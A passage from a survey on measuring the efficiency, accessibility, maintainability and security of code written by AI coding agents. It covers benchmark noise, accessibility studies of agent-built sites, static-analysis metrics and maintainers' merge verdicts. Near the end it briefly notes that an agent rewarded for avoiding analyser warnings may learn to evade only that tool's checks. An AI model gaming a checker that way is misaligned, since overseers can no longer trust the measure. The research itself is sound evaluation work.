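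| Benchmark | Tasks | Expert patch faster in every replay | Original rule met in every replay | Median change in running time | Median variation between replays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 | −54.2% | 3.8 points |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 | −0.03% | 1.4 points |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 | −56.0% | 2.4 points |

SWE-Perf had the least variation but the worst result, because its gains are tiny. It times ordinary unit tests, which seldom stress the code that the expert improved, and it accepts gains just above 5%. Its median change in the table is the gain that its statistical test supports, which is a stricter measure than the raw difference. Even so, it is hard to score an agent against an expert improvement that disappears on another machine.

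The GSO figure overstates the problem because its rule disqualifies a task if any timing test on any machine shows less than a 1.2-fold speedup. In 91 of the 102 tasks, the expert's patch was faster every time. Most GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks can therefore be used to tell a real optimisation from none, but GSO's strict 95% threshold is less reliable for patches close to it.

Single runs provide almost no evidence of a gain of a few percent. A credible report of such a gain needs repeated runs, the spread of their results and preferably a second type of machine. Ma and colleagues reserve particular processor cores and memory for each run, and their speedup ratios then vary by less than 0.5% between measurements on the same hardware. Heavier inputs also help because they make the real difference larger relative to the noise. *Synthesizing Performance Constraints for Evaluating and Improving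 Code Efficiency* describes a method that searches for valid inputs on which a program runs as slowly as possible.

Instruction counts are the most stable measure, so *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation* (2025) uses them as a training reward. But users experience running time, and a program can execute few instructions and still spend a long time waiting for data. Kadam tested 22 techniques meant to make generated code faster. All 22 shortened running times on EffiBench, but only nine improved the instruction score on EvalPerf. Kadam accepts a gain only if both measures show it. That may be too strict. Only two of the 44 techniques with other aims shortened running times, and random noise would not produce such a consistent difference between the two groups. The two benchmarks also use different problems, which could explain some of the disagreement.

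Results also vary because the same agent may find a very effective optimisation in one attempt and nothing in the next. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026) measured this variation by repeating whole agent runs on small, computation-heavy routines. With 40 routines, a comparison could reliably detect a 1.3-fold difference in speed for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but the difference had to be twofold for the more variable Qwen3.8-27B. Timing the finished code more carefully doesn't reduce this variation, so comparisons between agents also need repeated attempts or many tasks.

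### Memory and energy

A faster patch may use more of another resource, such as memory. Ma and colleagues found that agents often add caches, which store earlier results for reuse, where experts reduce the amount of work the code does. Code with a cache that keeps growing can run fast in a short timing test and later exhaust a server's memory. EffiBench records peak memory and memory use over time, but the main GSO and SWE-fficiency scores cover only running time.

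Researchers measure energy use less often. *PerfArena* (2026) points out that neither instruction counts nor simulations show how much energy a real machine uses. In one study that Kadam cites, the energy ranking of human-written and model-written code changed between a server, a PC and a Raspberry Pi, a small low-power computer.

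## Checking accessibility on the running site

Accessibility is also easiest to test on running code, because a browser assembles much of a modern page only after the site's scripts have started. Unlike speed, it has a published standard, the World Wide Web Consortium's Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG). The four principles of WCAG are that people must be able to perceive a page's content, operate its controls and understand both, and that the page must be robust enough to work with tools such as screen readers. Each principle has guidelines, and each guideline has "success criteria" that a page either meets or fails. The criteria have three levels, from A (the most basic) to AAA, and the usual target is AA. WCAG is the usual reference for complying with American and European accessibility law, so it is a fair standard even for tasks that don't mention accessibility.

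Three of the criteria show the range:

- Contrast (Minimum) requires a ratio of at least 4.5:1 between normal text and its background, or 3:1 for large text. The ratio is (L₁ + 0.05)/(L₂ + 0.05), where L₁ and L₂ are the luminance of the lighter and darker colour, from 0 for black to 1 for white. Black on white has a ratio of 21:1. The light grey that programmers write as #999999 has only about 2.8:1 on white, so it fails at any size.
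- Name, Role, Value requires every control to have a name and a type that software can read. The download page's unlabelled text box fails this criterion.
- Keyboard requires that people can do everything on the page without a mouse.

A checker such as axe-core loads the page in a browser and applies a list of rules to its elements. It calculates the contrast ratio between each piece of text and its background, and checks whether the code connects a text label to each form control. Its keyboard rules look for specific faults, such as a scrolling panel that the Tab key can't reach. *Human or LLM?* (Suh and Malek, 2025) explains that IBM's checker separates definite violations from "potential" ones and from questions for a human, because some rules can't determine whether there is a violation.

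These rules miss many barriers. According to HTTP Archive, which crawls 17 million sites a month, popular checkers each detect less than half of accessibility errors, and many WCAG criteria have no automatic test. For example, programmers leave an image's description blank to mark it as decoration, so a checker will pass an important chart with a blank description. *CodeA11y* (Mowar, Peng et al., 2025) reports that developers made this mistake by pasting in an assistant's placeholder. A rule that looks for a label also can't check whether the label makes sense.

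### Following a user through the site

A checker inspects only what is on the page when it runs. If the download site opened with a sign-in form, a scan of that page would never reach the unlabelled text box. Error messages, pop-up dialogs and charts often appear only after someone clicks or types. A button can also have enough contrast normally but too little when the pointer is over it.

Evaluators therefore need to operate the site as a user would and run the checker along the way. Huq, Haider and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites* for sites that coding agents had built from scratch. For each site, an AI agent wrote a "journey", a script that clicks and types through tasks such as creating a recipe and adding it to a weekly plan. At set checkpoints, the researchers saved the state of the page and ran three checkers on it (axe-core, IBM's checker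 and QualWeb). They merged the three reports by page element. They also used the journeys to test whether the site worked.

### Ninety sites, none fully accessible

Huq and colleagues had agents build 90 sites, 30 for each of three projects: a course catalogue, a meal planner and a travel journal with charts. The agents were Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, running GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro or Qwen 3.8 Max at various levels of reasoning effort. The prompts described the features and left the implementation to the agent, so the results measure the quality the agents produce by default.

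Eighty of the sites passed every functional test, and the average functional score was 97.83 out of 100, but every site had accessibility violations. Sites had an average of 80.43 faulty elements, ranging from 2 to 425, and violated an average of 3.61 different criteria.

All 90 sites failed the contrast criterion, with an average of 62.71 failing elements each. Huq and colleagues suggest that one low-contrast colour in a site's shared style can affect tables, buttons and secondary text throughout the site. If so, a few corrections might remove dozens of faults, but users with poor sight will encounter them until those corrections are made.

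The other faults depended more on the project. In 27 of the 30 meal planners, form controls lacked reliable names or labels, the same fault as in the download page's text box. In 18 of the 30 catalogues, keyboard users couldn't reach some scrolling areas, and 25 of the 30 travel journals had charts with faults such as missing names. One catalogue had a button that displayed "EpochHistory, in context" but was named "Go to course catalog" in its code. People who control a computer by voice usually say the words they can see, which might not activate this button.

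The choice of model mattered more than the choice of agent. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest average accessibility score, at 92.85 out of 100, and GPT-5.6 Sol the lowest, at 84.77. Huq and colleagues found no significant effect of the agent or of reasoning effort. But the best and worst of three runs of the same setup typically differed by 6.60 points, so comparing models on one site each would mostly reflect luck.

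The agents' logs help explain the results. In an average run, the agent took about 79 actions, nearly half of them to check its work. No run included a check specific to accessibility, although the agent mentioned accessibility in 39 of the 81 runs with readable reasoning summaries. So in many runs the agent evidently knew something about accessibility but never tested whether the site reflected it.

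### How a high score can hide an unusable site

Huq and colleagues calculate the accessibility score as

score = 100 × (1 − (VP + CB)/2)

VP, or "violation prevalence", is the share of the site's elements that have a violation. CB, or "criterion breadth", is the share of the checkers' criteria that the site violates at least once. If 80 of a site's 600 elements have a violation and the site violates 4 of 30 criteria, both shares are about 0.133 and the score is about 86.7.

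Suppose another site has only one faulty element among its 600, a "Submit" button that doesn't respond to the keyboard. Its score is about 98, but someone who can't use a mouse cannot send the form. The formula gives every faulty element the same weight, whether it is a pale caption or the only way to finish a task.

Adding harmless elements to a page also raises its score. If the first site gains 600 of them, VP halves and the score rises to 90, although every barrier is still there. WebAIM (2025), an organisation that scans the home pages of the top million websites every year, calls the ratio of errors to elements unreliable for this reason. In its 2025 scan, the average home page had 51 errors and 1,257 elements. In 2026, the average page had 56.1 errors (WebAIM, *Tolerating Inaccessibility*) and 1,437 elements (Agiledrop, *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement*).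 The ratio of errors to elements therefore fell from about 4.1% to 3.9%, even though the average page had more errors.

The score is useful for comparing versions of the same site. Knowing which tasks a person can complete with only a keyboard or a screen reader would be more useful for deciding whether to put a site online.

### What three blind testers found

Huq and colleagues also asked three blind testers to carry out tasks on some of the sites. The baseline sites had scored in the top quarter of those the agents built for each project.

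| Site | Problems reported by each tester | Faulty elements found by the checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Course catalogue | 4, 2, 3 | 6 |
| Meal planner | 10, 7, 5 | 15 |
| Travel journal | 2, 2, 3 | 25 |

All three testers had trouble on every site, which confirms that even high-scoring sites contain real barriers. The travel journal had the most faulty elements but caused few problems, while the meal planner was by far the hardest to use. This is probably partly because most of the checkers' findings are about low contrast, which doesn't affect someone who cannot see the screen. The planner also has long forms, where unlabelled controls do more harm.

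Three people and three sites are too few to show how well the checkers predict problems in general. The study also had no testers with low vision, so no one directly affected by the most common fault could say how much it mattered.

### Giving the agent accessibility instructions

A Skill is a file of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent can load when it seems relevant to a task. Huq and colleagues chose two from the 50 accessibility Skills that appeared in the most GitHub repositories. One was a general guide to auditing a site, and the other came with three scripts for checking contrast. They edited both so that the agent would load them after building the site, without the user asking. Then they repeated 24 of the original runs with each Skill.

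| Average result | No Skill | General Skill | Contrast Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility score | 88.06 | 92.13 | 92.56 |
| Elements failing the contrast criterion | 12.53% | 4.60% | 3.98% |
| Functional score | 97.44 | 78.43 | 94.27 |
| Runs with an accessibility check | 0 of 24 | 11 of 24 | 19 of 24 |

Both Skills raised the accessibility score, but no site became fully accessible. The improvement was less clear in the blind testers' results. For each project, they compared a site built with the general Skill against its original. Of the nine comparisons, five showed fewer problems with the Skill, three showed no change and one showed more. In total, the testers reported 38 problems on the original sites and 32 on the sites built with the Skill.

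With the general Skill, functional scores also fell by 19 points on average, and from 93.06 to 62.50 on the meal planner. Huq and colleagues don't isolate the cause. Agents made the accessibility repairs after the site was already working, so they may have broken features and not retested them. Some of the difference is chance, since functional scores also varied across repeated runs without a Skill, but chance alone is unlikely to produce an average loss this large over 24 pairs.

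Some repairs also created new accessibility faults. Agents gave controls longer, more descriptive names in the code that did not keep the words shown on the screen. This may help screen-reader users but causes trouble for people who use voice control. On the course catalogue, the average accessibility score fell slightly.

The contrast Skill looks like the better choice. It achieved about the same accessibility score as the general Skill with a functional loss of only 3 points, and nearly all the accessibility checks in its runs used its ready-made scripts. The general Skill left more of the testing to the agent, which did none in 13 of 24 runs.

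### Newer models on smaller tasks

The accessibility consultancy Intopia publishes a benchmark that covers more recent models, with results up to December 2026. Models build single components, such as a panel that expands when clicked, and Intopia grades the components with automatic tests, browser tests and an AI judge, plus a light human review. Without extra instructions, the eleven models in its table met from 88.5% (GPT-6 Luna) to 98.8% (Claude Fable 5.2) of the criteria. With Intopia's Skill, GPT-6 Luna reached 99%, and Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.1 Sol reached 100%.

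These results are much better than those of Huq and colleagues, but the tasks are also much easier. Intopia describes the current version as a proof of concept with the simplest components, and warns that a page combines dozens of them. If each component independently has a 95% chance of being fault-free, a page with 40 components has only a 13% chance of being fault-free. Testing single components also can't show whether a whole site is consistent or whether a user can get from one step to the next.

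Recent results for whole sites are less encouraging. AudioEye, a company that sells accessibility services, asked five AI coding tools to build a news site, an online shop and a financial services site that met WCAG. According to KESQ's *Study* (2026), the tools did not meet basic accessibility standards. AudioEye has a commercial interest in that finding, but it agrees with what Huq and colleagues found. A literature review, *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (2026), found few shared benchmarks, so nobody can yet say how much the differences between such results are due to the models rather than the tests.

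### Whether people do better

None of this shows that agents build less accessible sites than people do. Suh and Malek made the most direct comparison, using two older models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder. A model summarised each block of interface code from ten real web projects, and a separate copy of it rewrote the code from the summary, with no mention of accessibility. Suh and Malek then put the new code into the site and measured what share of the elements at risk of an accessibility violation had one.

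| Checker | Human code | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 0.425 | 0.347 | 0.348 |
| QualWeb | 0.125 | 0.105 | 0.113 |

IBM's checker found nearly half as many contrast violations and over 70% fewer faults in image descriptions in GPT-4o's code. But both models were worse than people at using ARIA, a set of code attributes that describe complex controls to screen readers and similar tools.

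The averages make the models' advantage look more general than it was. By IBM's checker, GPT-4o beat the human code on six of the ten projects, and two of those, Foundation and Flutter, account for over four-fifths of its average gain. The models also worked from summaries of human code and inherited the structure of the human pages, which is easier than designing a site. The two checkers also give very different results for the same pages. The rate for the Django project's human-written site was 0.894 with IBM's checker and 0.021 with QualWeb, so such rates are only comparable within one checker.

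WebAIM's survey is weak evidence that AI-generated pages are making the web less accessible. The share of home pages with detectable WCAG failures rose from 94.8% in 2025 to 95.9% in 2026, and Gullo (2026), in *AI Is Breaking the Web Faster Than It's Fixing It*, reports that many practitioners blame AI-generated pages. But the increase only returned the figure to its 2024 level, and Ott (2026), in *This, Still Not for Everyone*, thinks a statistician would call it normal variation. The rise in errors per page is harder to dismiss, but pages also became larger, and a scan can't be used to tell who or what wrote a page. The 95.9% also isn't fairly comparable with the agents' 100% failure rate, because Huq and colleagues used three checkers throughout each site and WebAIM used one on the home page.

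People and models often write code together. Mowar and colleagues watched 16 developers, nearly all students, edit the Kubernetes and BBC News websites with and without GitHub Copilot. Each task required some attention to accessibility, but the instructions didn't mention it. None of the developers, including the two who knew about WCAG, asked Copilot for accessible code, and using Copilot made no significant difference to the accessibility of the result.

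Mowar and colleagues then built CodeA11y, an extension that has Copilot write accessible code by default, passes on errors from a checker, and reminds the developer to finish steps such as describing an image. They tested it against ordinary Copilot with 20 other developers and graded the results from 0 (unacceptable) to 2 (good). Form labels improved most, from 0.5 with Copilot to 1.5 with CodeA11y. Button contrast rose from 0.7 to 1.3 and image descriptions from 0.1 to 0.7. With ten developers per tool on each task, only the form-label gain would pass a two-sided test at the 5% level.

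Many developers ignored the reminders or closed them unread. No developer using CodeA11y left an image description blank, but half wrote one that was no use to a blind user. A checker that only tests whether a description exists would pass these.

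## Measuring quality from the source text

Exploit tests, timing runs and browser journeys need a running program, and somebody has to build them for each task. Static analysis avoids most of that work. A tool reads the source code and reports every place that matches one of its rules. The analysis takes little effort to run, gives the same result each time on the same code, and works on any patch, including one for a company's own new feature. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) analysed 787,562 pairs of functions this way.

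Some tools need the code to compile. *Harnessing Large Language Models for Software Vulnerability Detection* (2024) mentions this for CodeQL and SpotBugs, two common analysers, so they may be unable to analyse a fragment of Java without its libraries.

### From text to warning

The tool first splits the text into tokens, such as names, numbers and brackets, and assembles them into a syntax tree. In the tree for a line that opens a file, the function call is one node and the file path is a branch beneath it. The tree usually omits comments, so putting the right call in a comment doesn't satisfy a rule about function calls.

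Bandit, a security scanner for Python, parses a program into a syntax tree and compares the nodes with its rules. In *Can LLMs Patch Security Issues?*, Alrashedy, Aljasser and colleagues (2023) show a sample warning about a GPT-4 program that built a database query by pasting a table name into a string. An attacker who chooses the table name may be able to change the query. But the rule only matches the way the program builds the query, and doesn't establish who chooses the name.

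To answer that, a tool has to follow data through the program. CodeQL, which belongs to GitHub, converts the code into a database that includes a graph of how values move, and analysts write queries to search it, as *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) explains. Li, Dutta and Naik (2024), in *IRIS*, define the search formally. Untrusted data enters the program at a "source", a dangerous operation is a "sink", and a "sanitizer" makes the data safe. The tool raises an alert when it finds a path

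v₁ → v₂ → … → v_k

where v₁ is a source, v_k is a sink and no node on the path is a sanitizer.

In the download function from the first section, the source is the file name that the user types. The code joins this name to the folder's path and passes the result to the sink, the operation that opens the file. Nothing in between checks that the path stays inside the folder, so the tool can report the flaw without anyone having to think of an unsafe file name, as an exploit test would require. Detection depends on the tool's lists of sources and sinks, which people mostly write by hand.

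### Complexity, duplication and the Maintainability Index

Code that is hard to change seldom contains one dangerous operation to search for, so tools measure its structure instead. Suppose the download feature looks up a report's title like this:

```python
def find_title(reports, name, user):
    for report in reports:
        if report.name == name:
            if report.draft and not user.is_editor:
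                return None
            return report.title
    return None
```

Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through the code. For one function, it equals the number of decisions plus one. The loop, the two "if" statements and the "and" are four decisions, so the complexity is 5. Thomas McCabe, who devised the measure, recommended a limit of 10.

Cognitive complexity, which SonarSource introduced in 2017, scores nested code higher because a reader has to keep the outer conditions in mind. The loop adds 1, the "if" inside it adds 2, the innermost "if" adds 3 and the "and" adds 1, for a total of 7. Four simple "if" statements in a row would also have a cyclomatic complexity of 5, but a cognitive complexity of only 4.

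Duplication is the share of lines that belong to blocks repeated elsewhere in the code. If an agent's patch adds 120 lines and 30 of them copy an existing helper function, a quarter of the patch is duplicated. A duplication detector will find the copied lines only if it scans the whole repository and not just the patch.

The Maintainability Index combines three measures: cyclomatic complexity G, the number of lines L, and "Halstead volume" V. The volume is N log₂ η, where N is the total number of operators and operands in the code and η is the number of distinct ones. The usual formula is

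MI = 171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 G − 16.2 ln L

and a higher score is supposed to mean code that is easier to maintain. Many tools rescale it to run from 0 to 100, and some add a bonus for comments.

The index mostly measures size. Doubling both V and L lowers it by 21.4 × ln 2, or about 14.8 points, and an equal drop would take more than 60 extra decisions. A long, plain function can therefore score worse than a short, convoluted one.

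### Scoring a patch instead of a project

A project's total number of warnings mostly reflects code that was there before the agent started. To judge a patch, an evaluator can run the tool before and after the change and match up the warnings, allowing for lines that only moved. The result, adjusted for size, is

net warnings per 1,000 changed lines = 1,000 × (added − removed) / changed lines

If a patch changes 200 lines, adds five warnings and removes two, the result is 15 net new warnings per 1,000 changed lines. The added and removed warnings are worth reporting separately, because tidying five comments doesn't make up for adding five unsafe queries. The raw counts matter too, because an agent can lower its rate by padding its patch with harmless lines.

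*SWE-NFI* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) also compares code before and after a change. Its benchmark has 188 tasks from merged pull requests in 48 Python projects. In each task, the agent is asked to improve the code without changing its behaviour, for example by adding documentation to a debugging module, so the benchmark measures how well agents improve quality on request. Agents don't see the 92 scoring rules, which cover five aspects of quality. For each aspect, the score is the share of rules the code satisfies after the change minus the share it satisfied before, in percentage points. Only outputs that pass checks on the code's behaviour receive a score, and even the best agent passed these checks with only 70.0% of its valid outputs.

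| Aspect | Rules | Human developers | Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 19 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 7.4 |
| Error handling | 12 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Use of libraries | 22 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Coding style | 25 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Logic patterns | 14 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.7 |

Logic patterns include limits on complexity and nesting. This is the only aspect on which all eight agent setups scored below the human mean, with averages from 0.0 to 1.3.

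The gap is too small to support much of a conclusion. One logic rule is worth 1/14, or 7.1 points, so Codex's shortfall of 0.2 points amounts to one fewer rule satisfied in about every 36 tasks. The averages also seem to include tasks aimed at other aspects, because a human change that satisfied even one more logic rule in a single file would score 7.1. The agents' averages exclude tasks where the agent failed the behaviour checks, while the human average covers all 188 tasks.

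The way Xue and colleagues chose the tasks also favours people, because they kept a change only if the human version had raised the score. They started with 226,955 records of changed files, drawn from pull requests with keywords related to the five aspects. In 93% of these records the score didn't move, and it fell slightly more often (7,566 times) than it rose (6,775). Either most of the keyword matches had little to do with quality, or the rules miss most of what developers do to improve it, or probably both.

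Fixed thresholds explain some of the misses. Under a complexity limit of 10, cutting a function from 30 to 11 still fails the rule, while cutting it from 11 to 10 satisfies it. In the debugging-module task, Claude Code satisfied four more rules and gained 21 points, while Codex satisfied two more and gained 10.5. Claude Code's documentation was also more thorough, but the documentation rules can't verify that a description is accurate, just as an accessibility checker can't verify that a label makes sense.

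### Adding five attributes together

SWE-NFI keeps its aspects separate. Pan and colleagues, whose benchmark has models build whole applications, also combine five attributes into one weighted score. Maintainability (M) counts for 36% of it, security (S) for 24% and robustness to invalid or extreme inputs for 16%. Efficiency counts for 12%, as does the use of memory and processor time. The weights follow an order of importance from an earlier survey of experts. The first two attributes, with 60% of the weight, come from static analysis:

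M = (g/b) / (1 + g/b), where g and b are the Maintainability Index of the generated application and of the human project

S = min(1, (b + 1)/(g + 1)), where g and b are now their numbers of high-risk security warnings

An application that exactly matches the human project gets only 0.5 for maintainability, and so 0.82 overall. This oddity of scale does little harm. The more serious problem is that a weighted sum fixes how much a gain in one attribute makes up for a loss in another. If the human project has no high-risk warnings and the generated one has a single warning, S falls from 1 to 0.5 and the total falls by 0.12. An application can earn the same 0.12 by matching the human project's speed instead of failing the speed tests altogether. That trade is more reasonable for a script that somebody will run once than for a bank's website.

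The rankings are hard to believe as well. GPT-4-Turbo, an old model, came first of 16 with 58.1%. The even older GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 55.1%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 49.6%, although its applications passed fewer functional tests (29.8% against 39.3%). GPT-3.5-Turbo gained 5.6 points over Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the two static measures after weighting, slightly more than its overall lead of 5.5 points. Neither measure requires the code to work, and an application with missing features may contain less code for a scanner to flag.

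Pan and colleagues show that the ranking hardly changes when they weight the attributes equally (a rank correlation of 0.98) or drop any one of them (0.90 to 0.99), but it changes a good deal when they add up ranks instead of scores (0.64). The ranking therefore doesn't depend much on the exact weights, but this doesn't make the total meaningful. Someone choosing a model would learn more from the five separate scores, which they also publish.

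### How often the tools are wrong

Different tools give very different results on the same code. Alrashedy and colleagues ran Bandit and CodeQL on programs by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama. The text of their paper says Bandit flagged 28% to 46% of the programs and CodeQL flagged 9.1% to 17%, and Kadam repeats these figures. Their detailed results have wider ranges, up to 48.5% for Bandit and 32.2% for CodeQL.

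Bandit and CodeQL ranked different models as safest. On one set of 150 prompts, Bandit flagged GPT-4's code most often (38.2%) and CodeLlama's least (28.6%), while CodeQL flagged CodeLlama's most often (20.7%) and GPT-4's least (10.1%). These models are obsolete, but if a study of newer ones used a single scanner, its ranking could also depend on which scanner it chose.

A disagreement doesn't show which tool is right, so Li and colleagues tested CodeQL on 120 vulnerabilities that people had confirmed in real Java projects. It found 27. In one that it missed, a scheduling library put a user's text into an error message and passed the message to a validation function that can run instructions embedded in it. CodeQL has hand-written entries for more than 360 library modules, but none of those entries marked that function as a sink. When Li and colleagues had GPT-4 label the library functions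 and filter the alerts, the combined system found 55. Many of the misses therefore came from gaps in those entries rather than from limits of the method.

False alarms are as big a problem. On average, about 90% of CodeQL's alerts in that test were false. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) reports a similar result for one class of Java weakness, where CodeQL raised 199 warnings and found 16 of the 49 real cases.

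Counts of maintainability warnings have a different weakness, because one rule can dominate them. Improta and colleagues took human-written functions from open-source projects and had three families of model write versions from the descriptions. The human Python functions had 429,247 warnings and those by OpenAI's model had 185,110, but 47% of the human warnings came from one rule against using parts of a program that a naming convention marks as internal. Developers often break this rule on purpose, and a different choice of rules would have removed most of the gap.

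Broken code can also get a good security score. Qwen2.5-Coder had the fewest C functions with security warnings, partly because about 16% of its outputs were missing or malformed, and the scanner can't find faults in code it can't parse. As with exploit tests, a security score means little unless the evaluator also checks that the code works.

Improta and colleagues also tested whether complex functions get more warnings, and found that the complexity measures mostly reflected length, since longer functions have more places for a warning to appear. In human-written Java, the correlation between cyclomatic complexity and the number of warnings fell from 0.49 to 0.13 once they controlled for length, and the correlation for the Maintainability Index went from −0.51 to −0.01. After the adjustment, no structural measure had a correlation stronger than 0.21 with security warnings, for any author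 or language. The models' functions were about half as long as the human ones, so unadjusted complexity scores unfairly favor the models.

This is weaker evidence against complexity measures than it sounds, because the outcome was the number of warnings from other analysers, not the bugs users met or the hours programmers spent on later changes. A measure could predict those hours well without being related to the warnings. Cognitive complexity has some direct support from human readers. Kadam cites a meta-analysis of about 24,000 ratings of 427 pieces of code, in which it correlated with how long people took to understand the code and how hard they found it. Results were mixed on whether they understood it correctly.

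### Using the counts as a screen

Evaluators can accept most of these findings and still use static analysis if they draw more limited conclusions from it. Kadam calls it cheap and reproducible but "weakly valid and tool-dependent", and recommends reporting results separately for each tool and type of weakness. Xue and colleagues advise developers to interpret a broken rule in the context of the project rather than assume they must fix it. Comparing the same code before and after a change also helps, because false alarms about untouched code appear in both scans and cancel out.

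Running several tools catches more flaws, though perhaps not many more. If two tools each found 22.5% of flaws and their detections were independent, together they would find about 40%. But tools with similar gaps in their lists will miss many of the same flaws, and each tool adds its own false alarms. Kadam also recommends a held-out measure for every attribute. This is sound advice because some developers feed analyser warnings back to the agent or reward it for avoiding them, and the agent may learn to avoid only that tool's warnings.

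As a screen, static analysis is better at directing a reviewer's attention than at showing that code is sound. A new warning gives the reviewer a specific line to look at, but a clean report is much less informative. Suppose 40% of patches contain a security flaw, and a scanner catches 22.5% of the flawed ones and never raises a false alarm. A patch with no warnings then has a 34% chance (0.31/0.91) of being flawed, only six points lower than before the scan.

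The screen is more useful for some attributes than for others. It suits the parts of maintainability that are visible in the text, such as duplication, unused code and deep nesting. A duplication detector can catch the copied helper function, which no functional test could. The screen can't show whether the overall design will suit the next feature.

For security, static analysis suits flaws with a recognisable form, such as a password written into the code or untrusted data that reaches a database query. Even for these, coverage is partial. *Security of LLM-generated Code* found that CodeQL addressed only some of the 25 common weaknesses the paper set out to study. Protections that depend on a policy are harder to check. In *QLCoder* (2025), a language model wrote CodeQL queries for known vulnerabilities. It succeeded for 31 of 48 that let users reach files outside a permitted folder, but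 for only one of four authentication flaws and neither of two cases of missing authorisation. The last two samples are tiny, but such flaws are hard to detect because the code may not specify who should be allowed to see what.

Performance and accessibility are harder to measure from the source text. An analyser can flag some wasteful constructions, but the search in `find_title` is an ordinary loop with a complexity well under McCabe's limit. It becomes a problem only when the list holds a million reports, and the source doesn't show the list's length. A tool can spot a text box with no label when the whole form is in one file, but a checker that runs in the browser will find more on sites whose scripts build the page.

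## Asking whether a maintainer would merge the code

A duplication detector can find the thirty copied lines in the download patch, but it can't measure how much the copying matters. If the project is about to retire the old helper, a separate copy may be the right choice. The project's maintainers, who review patches and decide which to merge, are the people most likely to know how much it matters.

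Judging the scope of a change also requires this kind of knowledge. Suppose the agent tidied five unrelated files while adding the download page. Every test still passes, and the number of code smells may fall. But the reviewer has five more files to check, and a colleague with unfinished work in one of them now has a conflict to resolve. Projects differ in whether they would accept the cleanup.

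A maintainer's verdict also matters in practice, because a patch that nobody will merge is of little use however well it does on a benchmark. But expert reviewers are expensive and disagree with each other, and a verdict on one patch is weak evidence about the next.

### Maintainers' verdicts on passing patches

In March 2026, METR published a study in which four active maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest, all projects in SWE-bench Verified. Of the model patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and didn't tell the maintainers where any patch came from. The maintainers worked in GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave the main reason.

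The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human patches, so METR divides each model's merge rate by 0.68. An adjusted score of 100% means the model did as well as the human patches. For example, a model with mergeable patches for 34% of the tasks gets an adjusted score of 50%. On average, merge rates were 24.2 percentage points below the test scores with the adjustment and 34.9 points below without it.

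These two gaps are enough to work out the averages. If A is the share of tasks on which a model passes the tests and M the share on which maintainers would merge its patch, then

A − M = 34.9 and A − M/0.68 = 24.2

which gives M ≈ 23 and A ≈ 58. So out of 100 tasks, the average model passed the tests on 58 and wrote a mergeable patch for 23. If the maintainers had accepted its passing patches as often as they accepted the human ones, the second number would have been 39.

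The 68% figure is uncertain because it comes from 47 patches, and METR's error bars don't include that uncertainty. A 95% interval for that figure runs from about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap anywhere from about 16 to 30 points. The gap is therefore real, but its exact size is uncertain.

The maintainers rejected a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged, but most of the disagreement seems to have been about finishing touches. They rated the average human patch as 90% of the way to being mergeable, and about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way. METR checked whether the agents' patches were also failing only on such details by counting every patch rated above 80% as a success. The agents' adjusted scores were still only about half of their test scores, so strictness about details doesn't explain the gap.

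### Reasons for rejection, and the trend

Maintainers chose among three main reasons for requesting changes: the patch didn't fix the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was too low, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards. The first two are functional failures that the tests missed, so the 24 points reflect weak tests as well as poor quality.

The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found that more of its passing patches didn't work properly. Claude Opus 4 had about the same merge rate as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its failures were only about code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models on code quality.

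METR also estimated that merge rates were rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. This is weak evidence, because the standard error is 5.5 points and the trend is based on five models. Without GPT-5, which was not the best model when it came out, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, merge rates rose faster than test scores.

The gap looks larger when METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and 8 minutes when it meant that maintainers would merge the code. But SWE-bench tasks don't vary much in length, so METR is confident only that the difference is large.

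### What the agents were not allowed to do

The most important caveat is that the agents had one attempt and no feedback. Human contributors usually revise and resubmit when a maintainer asks for changes, and the 47 human patches were the versions that projects had accepted. Many of the agents' rejected patches might have needed only one more round of revision. METR therefore doesn't claim that agents can't write mergeable code, and thinks that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems.

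Other conditions helped the agents. METR removed leftover debugging files from the agents' patches and asked maintainers to overlook missing tests, though a real project might well require them. The maintainers also reviewed the patches without the automatic checks that normally run on a new patch, although they knew that the patches had passed a set of tests.

The blinding was imperfect too, because a maintainer might remember a human patch that the project had merged, or recognise an agent's style. With so few reviewers, one person's standards can strongly affect the results. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest, and the Sphinx and pytest figures each depend on a single maintainer.

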